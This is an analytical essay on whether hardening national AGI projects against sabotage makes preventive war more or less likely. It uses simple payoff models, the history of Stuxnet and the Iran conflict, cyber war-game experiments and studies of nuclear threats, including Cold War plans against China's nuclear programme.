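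Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging when a state might attack another's AI programme. Its four variables, as quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), are the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The shift in power largely determines V, while effectiveness and costs correspond to p and C.

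The fourth variable changes the value of doing nothing. Suppose war means a loss of 90 and V is 100, so that attacking a hardened project is worth −20. A rival that expects peace does nothing. But if it thinks there is an even chance that it will have to fight an equally damaging war later, doing nothing is worth −45, and attacking now looks like the smaller loss.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their paper, reaches the same conclusions. This reverses the usual picture, in which the country that is behind attacks. A country that already has AGI might have better weapons, which would raise its chance of success and reduce the harm it suffered, and it would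 already know that the technology worked. If the country that is behind hardened its project, it could therefore also become more likely to be attacked.

The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI could become would help them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

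#### Reasons to expect a lower V

Fearon doubts that leaders should be so alarmed, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AGI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power in a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because a determined enemy could smuggle bombs in.

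Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the AI race and still be secure against conquest. The states best able to threaten major war would then have the least need to. But the argument would do little to reassure a government that fears losing control of AI altogether. Fearon takes no position on that danger, and a nuclear arsenal wouldn't obviously help against it.

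This disagreement can change whether the model predicts an attack. Suppose a rival would count another state gaining a decisive strategic advantage as a loss of 200. Delaney put the chance of that above 50%, which would make V more than 100. A reader who replied to Delaney after studying the question put it below 10%, which would make V less than 20. If the rival would count war as a loss of 60, it would attack a hardened project if it agreed with Delaney, but not if it agreed with the reader.

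The rival's decision depends on what its leaders believe, as Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. They may overestimate the danger or not feel threatened at all. China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case V could be close to zero, and hardening would have little effect on the risk of war.

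Desperation, by contrast, makes a rival more willing to go to war. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative seemed unbearable. In the model, a rival with V = 400 would accept a war with losses of 60 even if it had only a 20% chance of success, since the expected value of war would still be 20 (0.2 × 400 − 60).

### The assumptions that matter most

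In the simple model, hardening leads to war because it makes sabotage useless but barely affects the chance that war will succeed. That might be true of a project with excellent cybersecurity in an ordinary building, but it is less likely for one deep underground. If war costs 60 and V is 100, the rival stops considering war once its chance of success falls below 60%. Protecting a project against both hackers and bombs could therefore be safer than protecting it only against hackers, as long as the rival doesn't respond with a larger war.

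The model also omits options between sabotage and war. Suppose export controls have a 20% chance of stopping the project and reduce the rival's payoff by 5. Their expected payoff is then 15, compared with 10 for war. Adding even one mediocre alternative can therefore change the rival's decision, although export controls may work too slowly to help in the last months of a project.

Sabotage may also be worthwhile even when it usually fails. Mueller notes that deterrence by denial doesn't work if attacks take few resources. A single attempt with a 5% chance of success is barely worth making, but ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt reduces the rival's payoff by 1, the whole campaign is worth about 30, three times as much as war. Hardening would have to withstand years of such attempts before it drove the rival to anything worse. Real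 attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the defender would learn from each one.

Leaders also might not simply compare averages. When war costs 60, the average of 10 comes from a 70% chance of gaining 40 and a 30% chance of losing 60. A cautious leader might refuse that gamble, while one who already expected to lose everything might take a worse one.

Finally, the model has one attacker and one defender, but in practice both states may have projects and both may attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as each choosing whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the contest even less stable. If only one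 state hardened its project, it could keep sabotaging the other without being sabotaged itself. The other would fall further behind and have more reason to fear losing, so hardening could raise V as well as reduce the chance that sabotage works.

If both sides hardened their projects and neither was willing to fight, they would still compete. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies a race in which neither country can attack and each decides only whether to speed up at the expense of safety. When the advantage of finishing first outweighs the perceived risks of rushing, both countries are likely to speed up. A rival that gives up on both sabotage and war may therefore put its effort into building superintelligence faster, and take more risks.

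## Has sabotage kept rivals out of war before?

In Schram's hassling models, sabotage can prevent a war by slowing down a rival that is growing stronger. Iran is the best-documented real case. The United States and Israel sabotaged its nuclear programme for years, and both eventually went to war with it. That outcome matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare the proposal to American efforts against Iran. Researchers have also studied the question with surveys and war games, where they can give some players a cyber option and withhold it from others.

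### Stuxnet and the Israeli air strike

In 2006 Iran resumed enriching uranium at Natanz, an underground plant. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged President George W. Bush to consider bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The administration reviewed its military options several times and concluded that a strike would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had already spent years slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies, with little effect.

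According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), Bush therefore approved a more ambitious kind of sabotage. American and Israeli programmers built the Stuxnet worm, which caused Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, to destroy themselves. Expectations were low, and one participant said the goal was only to "throw a little sand in the gears".

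Officials told Sanger that Washington also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. Israel would hold back only if it believed the worm was working, so the Americans involved Israel in every part of the operation. Barack Obama, who inherited the programme in 2009, told aides that if it failed there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy. Israel might then attack and start a wider war.

If this account is right, sabotage replaced an air strike for both governments. But some of the officials had worked on the secret programme they were describing, and they had reason to give it credit. Ehud Barak, who was Israel's defence minister at the time, gave other reasons for the lack of a strike in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that Israel's leaders had wanted to strike between 2010 and 2012, but that the head of the army had not considered the plan ready and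 two senior ministers had later backed out. The worm may have made those doubters more willing to wait, but Israel could well have held back without it.

### How much time did sabotage buy?

The last attacks in the series temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges, or about 20%, according to Sanger. The 11% that MIRI cites is probably a share of all the centrifuges Iran had installed, including those it was not running.

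D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a legal teaching case that shares Sanger's title, reprints a 2010 analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute also put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges, but it thought Iran had replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010. Sanger dates the largest loss to the summer of 2010, after the worm had escaped onto the internet. More centrifuges had broken than usual, and the institute considered the worm a reasonable explanation, but it could not be certain because it did not know every step of the attacks or how the plant's control system had responded. It judged that the attackers had failed if they wanted to destroy the whole plant, but might have succeeded for a while if they only wanted to set Iran back unnoticed.

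The Obama administration estimated internally that sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. By 2012 Iran had enough fuel for five or more weapons, with further enrichment.

Even a two-year delay can't explain why war didn't come until 2025. At most, sabotage helped hold off war until November 2013, when Iran accepted an interim deal to limit its nuclear work. A fuller agreement followed in 2015, and for the next three years it restrained Iran far more than any worm had. This was close to what Obama had hoped for when he used sabotage to leave time for diplomacy. A rival that sabotaged an AI project would also need diplomacy to follow, because a delay is much less useful if nobody uses it to negotiate.

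### From sabotage to war

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Assassins kill four Iranian nuclear scientists |
| July 2015 | Iran and six world powers agree on limits to its nuclear programme |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the agreement |
| June 2019 | Donald Trump calls off air strikes on Iran, and the American military launches a cyberattack |
| July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge workshop at Natanz |
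| November 2020 | Assassins kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear work |
| April 2021 | Saboteurs cut the power at Natanz, and Iran begins enriching uranium to 60% |
| June 2025 | Israel bombs Iran for twelve days, and the United States strikes three nuclear sites |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran |

The clearest example of a cyberattack taking the place of bombs is from June 2019. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump approved air strikes but cancelled them at the last moment. The United States launched a cyberattack instead, which let it respond without killing anyone. But the dispute was over the drone and attacks on shipping, and the cyberattack did nothing to stop a weapons programme. The restraint didn't last long either, as an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals,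 in January 2020.

The later sabotage at Natanz may have made war more likely. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required more enrichment and less cooperation with inspectors. After an attack cut power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran presented its move to 60% enrichment as a response. Uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, about 90%. Iran might have taken these steps anyway, because the United States had already left the nuclear agreement and Iran wanted leverage. Still, each act of sabotage gave Iranian hardliners an argument for speeding up the nuclear program.

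Covert work also helped prepare the attack itself. Israeli officials said their agents had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against air defences and missile launchers as the bombing began in June 2025. A government that spends years placing agents inside a rival's territory can use them for sabotage in peacetime or to support an invasion or air campaign later, and the rival can't easily tell which it is facing.

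#### What else could explain the war

By 2025, attacking Iran had become much less dangerous for Israel. In autumn 2024, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October it had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Iran lost another ally that December when the Syrian government fell. In the simple model, an attack had become more likely to work, and the expected harm to Israel had fallen. These changes explain the timing of the war better than any change in sabotage does. Israel's agents were still very active inside Iran in June 2025, so a lack of covert options was not why it went to war.

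Diplomacy had also failed so far. The 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear program had broken down after the United States withdrew from the deal, and new talks in the spring of 2025 had not produced another. However, American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again within days when Israel attacked, so it was not clear that the talks were over.

Changes of leadership explain less than one might expect, even though Bush, Obama and Joe Biden all declined to bomb Iran's nuclear sites before Trump returned to office. Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu had both held back earlier, when Iran was stronger. Trump called off a strike in 2019, and Netanyahu was prime minister of Israel both then and during the debates of 2010 to 2012.

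Until about 2013, sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme probably helped to postpone war, and negotiators were then able to use the delay. After 2018, sabotage seems to have accompanied escalation more than it replaced it. This judgement concerns a single case and relies partly on anonymous officials. Someone who thinks Israel would never have struck alone could reasonably conclude that Stuxnet made no difference to the risk of war.

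#### Hardened sites and nuclear weapons

Iran had hardened its programme too. It built its enrichment plant at Fordow deep inside a mountain, where Israel's bombs could not reach it. This did not prevent an attack, but it meant Israel needed help from the United States, which had larger bombs and the aircraft to carry them. After the American strikes, an early intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. The higher figure is about the same as the Obama administration's estimate for Stuxnet, which killed nobody. War followed only eight months after the American strikes.

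No country could bring in a stronger ally against the United States or China in the same way. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its enemies could bomb it without risking their own destruction. Its attacks on Israel and the Gulf states did real harm, but a nuclear power could do far more. Iran's case is therefore better evidence of how sabotage and diplomacy interact than of how likely a great power would be to start a war.

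North Korea is a better guide to what happens when war would be very destructive. In 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried to sabotage its nuclear programme with a worm similar to Stuxnet, but failed because it could not get into North Korea's isolated networks. In effect, the programme was hardened against cyber sabotage. North Korea had tested a nuclear device in 2006 and its artillery could hit Seoul, so the United States relied on sanctions and diplomacy instead of going to war, while the arsenal grew. One case can't settle the matter, but here the loss of sabotage as an option led the United States to accept the programme.

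### Do people see cyberattacks as milder than bombs?

Sabotage can replace war only if the victim's reaction doesn't lead to one. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied such reactions in a survey of almost 1,100 Americans, which they describe on the website Good Authority.

Each participant read about a cyberattack, a conventional air strike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with harm ranging from mild to severe. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of participants were willing to retaliate with air strikes after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional air strike and 62% after a nuclear attack.

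Kreps and Schneider offer several possible reasons. People may be unable to picture a cyberattack that kills thousands, since no cyberattack has done so. Cyberattacks are also harder to trace, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later, without the fear that bombs cause.

The 13-percentage-point gap between cyberattacks and conventional attacks is real, but 42% is still a lot of people. Sabotage of an AI project would probably kill nobody, which should make the public less angry, but it might cost a great deal of money. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack in kind, but become willing to go further as economic damage and deaths increase. Earlier surveys reviewed in *Responding to Uncertainty* also found support for retaliation after cyberattacks that caused casualties, and a preference for restraint after election interference.

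Shandler's *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* argues from another survey experiment that a leader can satisfy voters who expect military force with even a minor cyberattack that has little practical effect. If so, the owner of a sabotaged project could respond with a minor cyberattack and not escalate further.

These surveys cover the public, which might never learn of sabotage against a secret project. Officials are harder to predict. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes games in which American policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack and had no coherent framework for thinking about it. A rival planning sabotage could not safely assume that such a government would respond mildly.

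### War games with and without a cyber option

*How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) came closest to testing what hardening might do. It placed players in a military dispute between two equally powerful rivals and randomly chose which players could respond with cyber operations. Players with this option behaved less aggressively than those without it, because they used it in place of harsher measures. Those without it chose more conventional and more escalatory actions, whether or not the crisis had started with a cyberattack.

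An earlier, similar experiment gives an idea of how large the effect might be. In it, 400 people, just over half of them students and a quarter members of the armed forces, responded to a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Each chose three responses from a list that the designers had scored from mild to severe. About 30% of those with cyber options chose a harsher-than-average combination, compared with about 45% of those without.

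Taking away the cyber option therefore made harsh responses about one and a half times as common. But few people in either group wanted a fight, and only 20 of the 400 said at the outset that they wanted to escalate. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes another survey, in which about 52% of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred something more aggressive. People this reluctant may behave very differently from leaders who think their country's survival is at stake.

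In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, Fischerkeller argues that Jensen and Valeriano's earlier experiments could not show that cyber options calm a crisis. The researchers decided which responses counted as mild, and no opponent reacted to those responses. A real opponent could mistake an action meant as a mild signal for the start of an attack. Fischerkeller also notes that no two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, so there are no real cases to compare with the experiments.

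These results are also hard to apply to AI because people in the games replaced one signal with another, which is easier than replacing a war with sabotage. Many gestures can show resolve, and a cyberattack may do so as well as a naval exercise, but a government that wants to stop an AI project needs a method that will actually stop it.

#### Games in which cyberattacks accompanied force

Officials playing longer games have been much less likely to see cyberattacks as safe. Schneider studied war games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, and wrote about them for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fischerkeller recounts that in five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons. They often said they held back because cyberattacks could "lead to nuclear war". These players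 hadn't treated cyberattacks as an early alternative to force, so losing the cyber option would not have deprived them of one.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, tested more directly, with over 500 players, whether players substituted cyber operations for other measures, used them to support military operations, or used them to add something new. Before war broke out, players mostly used cyber operations alongside diplomacy to influence how others saw the crisis. Once the fighting had grown, players used them to support military operations. The cyber operations had little effect on the overall level of violence.

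Schneider's findings conflict with those of Jensen and colleagues, and differences in study design may partly explain why. Schneider's teams discussed a crisis together and wrote a plan that could combine many actions, so they had less need to choose between a cyberattack and something else. A real government could also do both.

Whether sabotage keeps rivals out of war may also depend on timing. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations relieve pressure in fairly peaceful times, because they give leaders nonlethal options, but can make an acute crisis more dangerous. This fits Iran quite well, since Stuxnet began years before any war and Israel's covert operations in June 2025 were part of a war. Sabotage of an AI project might likewise be most useful early on, when a rival still expects other chances.

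Some cyberweapons could make war more tempting. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team governed a nuclear-armed state where a neighbour had stirred up a revolt. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, some were vulnerable to such a weapon, some had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

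No team used nuclear weapons in the first, milder crisis. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered a nuclear strike. Among teams with the cyberweapon, 21% of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. No team without the cyberweapon did. These percentages represent only a few teams, but those that thought they could disable the enemy's arsenal took greater risks, while vulnerable teams tended to become more cautious about using their own nuclear weapons.

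Hardening an AI laboratory would not take away a rival's weapons against nuclear command systems, which are very different from those that disrupt a laboratory. The rival could therefore lose its ability to sabotage the project but keep the kind of cyberweapon that made these players bolder, which would be worse than losing both.

#### Threats of sabotage

MAIM depends on threats as well as attacks, and a successful threat is hard to study because the action it deters never happens. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) designed a game called Tantalus to address this problem. Players chose an action, saw any threats others had made against it, and could then change their minds before acting. The researchers recorded these changes across 394 games with 1,090 players.

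Threats of cyberattack changed fewer players' minds than nuclear threats. Booth and Reddie think this was because players found cyberattacks less frightening, not because they doubted the other side could carry them out. A rival that can no longer threaten an AI project with cyberattack has therefore lost a fairly weak threat. The threat may be stronger against an AI project than it was against the players, though, because the project's owner has more to fear from a cyberattack that could destroy years of work than a player has from general disruption.

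The game also suggests that, instead of hardening its project, a government could try to protect it by warning that it would punish sabotage. Players planning a cyberattack were just as likely to back down when threatened as players planning a conventional attack. Yet players made far fewer threats against cyberattacks, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable. Relying on a warning would leave the rival able to sabotage the project in an emergency, but it would also add another threat to an already tense relationship.

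### Sabotage in AI tabletop exercises

The most direct evidence about AI comes from the tabletop exercises *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, which Abecassis described for MIRI. Covert sabotage slowed both sides without halting either, a dynamic Abecassis calls stable. This mildly supports the idea that sabotage can take the place of war, because the teams had a way to act on their fears and the contest continued.

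But these games can't show that sabotage kept the teams out of war. The teams might have been just as cautious without it, as the Americans were with North Korea. Organisers could test this by running the exercise many times, giving some teams projects that are almost impossible to sabotage, and counting how often their rivals turn to open force.

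## Would anyone believe a threat of major war over an AI project?

A rival that can no longer sabotage a hardened AI project can still threaten to go to war over it. The project's owner then has to judge whether the rival means it. Major war is much more frightening than sabotage, but a threat of war is harder to believe.

### Weighing the danger against the doubt

Let q be the owner's estimate of the chance that the rival will carry out its threat if the project goes ahead. Let D be the damage the owner would then suffer. The threat deters the owner if q × D is greater than G, the owner's gain from going ahead. The numbers below are only illustrative.

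| Threat | q | D | q × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |
| Major war, if the owner has serious doubts | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Major war, if the owner hardly believes it | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

If G is 15, the owner stops in the first two cases and carries on in the third. The threat of war deters the owner as much as the threat of sabotage when q is only 1.8%, so a threat that is probably a bluff can still work. But in this example the owner would ignore a 1% chance of war and give in to a 3% chance, and no intelligence agency can tell the two apart.

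Hardening removes the threat in the first row and leaves the rival with one of the others, for which D is higher and q is lower. Hardly anyone doubts that D would be enormous, so the argument is mostly about q.

If the owner could instead develop superintelligence more slowly alongside the rival, G is only the extra benefit of getting there alone. People can easily overestimate G by counting the whole value of superintelligence. Delaney thinks a settlement that left both the United States and China as major powers could still satisfy most American objectives, which would make G fairly small. But a government set on dominance might put G at 200, and would then give in only if it thought war was more than 20% likely.

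The rival also has to convince the owner that stopping would keep it safe. Suppose the owner sees a 5% chance of war if it goes ahead and a 4% chance even if it stops. Stopping then lowers the risk by only one percentage point, so the threat weighs 10 instead of 50.

### Why the owner might call the bluff

The United States had a similar problem in the 1950s. In January 1954 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the country would deter aggression with its "massive retaliatory power", meaning nuclear weapons, instead of matching communist armies everywhere. This was cheaper than keeping large forces abroad. Critics such as the political scientist William Kaufmann replied that communist governments would not expect the United States to start a nuclear war over a small conflict in Asia, especially once Soviet bombers could reach American cities. If an enemy tested the threat,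 the president would have to either start a nuclear war or accept a humiliating retreat.

An example came within months, in May 1954, when communist forces defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and the United States stayed out of the battle. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) lists it as a crisis in which Washington made no nuclear threat. In the 1960s the United States moved to "flexible response", which gave it milder options for smaller conflicts. A rival facing a hardened AI project would be in much the same position as Dulles, though not by choice.

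Later crises mostly support the critics. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behaviour. Threats by nuclear-armed states worked 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, its threats worked 16% of the time. After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the stakes, the military balance and other factors, having nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference.

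They explain this partly by the limits of nuclear weapons. Most demands are for something the threatening state wants to acquire, such as territory or hostages, which nuclear weapons cannot seize. Using them would also bring sanctions and new enemies, and the threatening state has little reason to accept those consequences when its survival is seldom at stake.

This explanation fits AI only in part. A rival that wants to stop a project needs to destroy it, not seize it, and may well believe that its own survival is at stake. But most of the targets that defied nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China do, so a nuclear attack on either would risk nuclear retaliation, which would be far worse for the attacker than losing trade and friends.

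#### Ten nuclear threats

Few of the threats in that study involved nuclear weapons, because Sechser and Fuhrmann counted every threat by a nuclear-armed state to learn whether merely owning the weapons helps. Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and signalled, in words or by moving its forces, that it might use nuclear weapons. They found ten such threats since 1945 and judged that three worked.

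| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Worked, though the Soviet Union attacked Japan in the same week |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Failed (they left because of American economic pressure) |
| 1958 and 1961 | Soviet Union, the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failed both times |
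| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Worked, with American concessions |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Failed in June, worked after a second threat in August |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failed |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Failed (Egypt complied, very likely for other reasons) |
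| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | Failed after superficial concessions |

Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and none involved a demand that a country give up a technology. The Cuban case comes closest, but the Soviet Union could take its missiles home and keep them. A government that stopped its superintelligence project might feel it was giving up much more.

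#### Fear of retaliation

The owner may also doubt the threat because an attack would put the rival itself in danger. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war. The United States might answer even a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably be more dangerous still. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war. If Washington expects them to reason this way, it has little reason to stop its project.

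The owners that a rival most needs to frighten may be the hardest to frighten. Downes and Glaser argue that states that are weak or care little about the dispute tend to give way early in a crisis. Those still holding out when someone makes a nuclear threat are usually determined and have already taken the other side's weapons into account. An owner that has spent years and several hundred billion dollars preparing its project to withstand an attack has presumably considered the risk of war and decided to continue.

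This would not apply to an owner that did not expect the threat, such as a government that had hardened its project only to prevent theft. Downes and Glaser expect a surprise threat to work best for a state with a large nuclear advantage, like the United States against Japan in 1945. If the two countries could destroy each other, the owner would mainly learn from a surprise threat that its rival cared more than it had thought.

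### Why a small chance of war might be enough

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, suggested a way round the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A state can make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by taking steps that might lead to nuclear war through an accident or a loss of control. It then does not have to convince anyone that it would start a war on purpose. For example, it could put its nuclear forces on alert or move missiles closer to the enemy, and keep taking such steps until the enemy gives in.

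Suppose one such step carries a 2% chance of a war that neither side wants. If the owner would lose 1,000 in a war, its expected loss from the step is 20, which is more than the gain of 15 in the earlier example. If the rival would also lose 1,000, and stopping the project is worth 100 to it, the step makes sense only if it thinks the owner is more than 20% likely to back down. It would not be absurd for the rival to think so. Hardening a laboratory does not prevent this kind of threat, because the rival can make it without reaching the laboratory.

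Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that leaders gamble in this way, because leaders dislike losing control of events. In their data, nuclear-armed states backed up their demands with shows of force 78% of the time and other states did so 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If nuclear weapons made leaders more willing to gamble, the gap should have been wider.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best example of Schelling's idea, but even there the result was mixed. President Kennedy blockaded the island, prepared to invade it and raised the alert level of American nuclear forces. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to expect an invasion that would turn into a nuclear war, and agreed to withdraw his missiles. But Kennedy, who was also frightened, promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser conclude that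 fear of nuclear war drove both leaders to make concessions.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes nuclear crises as auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the result can outbid a stronger opponent, whereas in a war fought without nuclear weapons the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A rival that expected to lose its independence might therefore accept more risk than a project owner that only hoped to get ahead. Fearon doubts that AI could threaten the independence of a nuclear-armed state, but the rival's leaders may disagree.

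#### Does a bigger arsenal help?

Some statistical work contradicts the sceptics. In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two studies with conflicting results (CNAS 2014). One was *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, an earlier version of Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument. In the other, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. Kroenig called this finding "strong and unambiguous" on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva.

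The two studies measure different things. Kroenig looks at who came out ahead in a crisis, whether or not anyone made a threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database Kroenig used records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. By Downes and Glaser's count, only 17% of Kroenig's cases contain a nuclear threat.

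Success rates can also mislead. A post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of a strong state that demands 90% of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30%. If each gets its way half the time, the strong state gains much more despite having the same success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states made more ambitious demands. Only 51% of those states' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72% for other states. That is reassuring, although the figures cover what the demands were about, not how much was demanded. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a reviewer raised the further problem that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons in the first place.

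If Kroenig is right, the United States could threaten a Chinese AI project more effectively than China could threaten an American one, because its arsenal is larger. Downes and Glaser disagree, arguing that extra warheads give neither side more leverage once each could destroy everything the other values, even after suffering a first strike. The 2026 version of their paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, keeps their main argument.

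#### When survival is at stake

Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats can be believable when a state is defending its own existence. This exception matters for AI because a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence may see an attack as self-defence. Downes and Glaser also expect that moral and political objections to using nuclear weapons will weaken when a state's vital interests are at stake.

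But the owner has to know that its rival sees things this way. If the owner considers its own intentions harmless, it may think the rival is exaggerating when it talks about survival. The rival would then need to show its alarm by doing something costly, such as a long military mobilisation.

Hardening could also make the threat of war slightly easier to believe. Downes and Glaser argue that people doubt a nuclear threat when the state making it has a less drastic option, because they expect it to use that option instead. A rival that could still hack a project would try that first. Once hacking has failed, this reason for doubt disappears. The owner might then raise its estimate of q for major war from 1% to 3%. That is still far below the 90% for sabotage, but with a gain of 15, it is enough to change the owner's decision.

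### Two threats against China's nuclear programme

No state has yet threatened major war over an AI project. The closest historical comparisons may be American and Soviet plans to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, because both powers considered using force against a technology they feared.

#### The United States, 1963–64

William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate over China's nuclear program in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). According to the National Security Archive (2001), where both worked, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in covert paramilitary forces. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), also from the Archive, reproduces a diary entry about a June 1963 White House meeting where such an "accidental drop" came up.

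The planning continued under President Johnson. The military studied several options, including nuclear ones, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it was not interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the United States did not attack.

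One reason was that some officials did not think a Chinese bomb would change much. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study that argued the bomb need not limit American military action in Asia, because the United States would remain far stronger. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably.

The United States never made an open threat, so the case cannot show whether China would have believed one. It does show how reluctant a government can be to carry out such an attack, since the United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A state that attacked an American or Chinese AI project today would be taking a much greater risk. However, its advisers might also be telling it that superintelligence would change everything, whereas Rusk heard that the Chinese bomb would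 change little.

#### The Soviet Union, 1969

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was on very bad terms with the Soviet Union. That March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed border island and killed about 30 soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted China to resume border talks, but China refused.

In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao Zedong, China's leader, paid little attention, apparently because he thought Moscow cared too little about the border to start a nuclear war over it. In August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the United States, how they would react to a nuclear strike on those sites. The director of the CIA told reporters about the enquiries, and the news reached Beijing.

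This time China's leaders took the threat seriously. They ordered people and factories out of the big cities and told residents to dig air-raid shelters. In October they left Beijing and put China's nuclear forces on full alert. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), this is the only time China has done so. On 7 October they agreed to talks without conditions.

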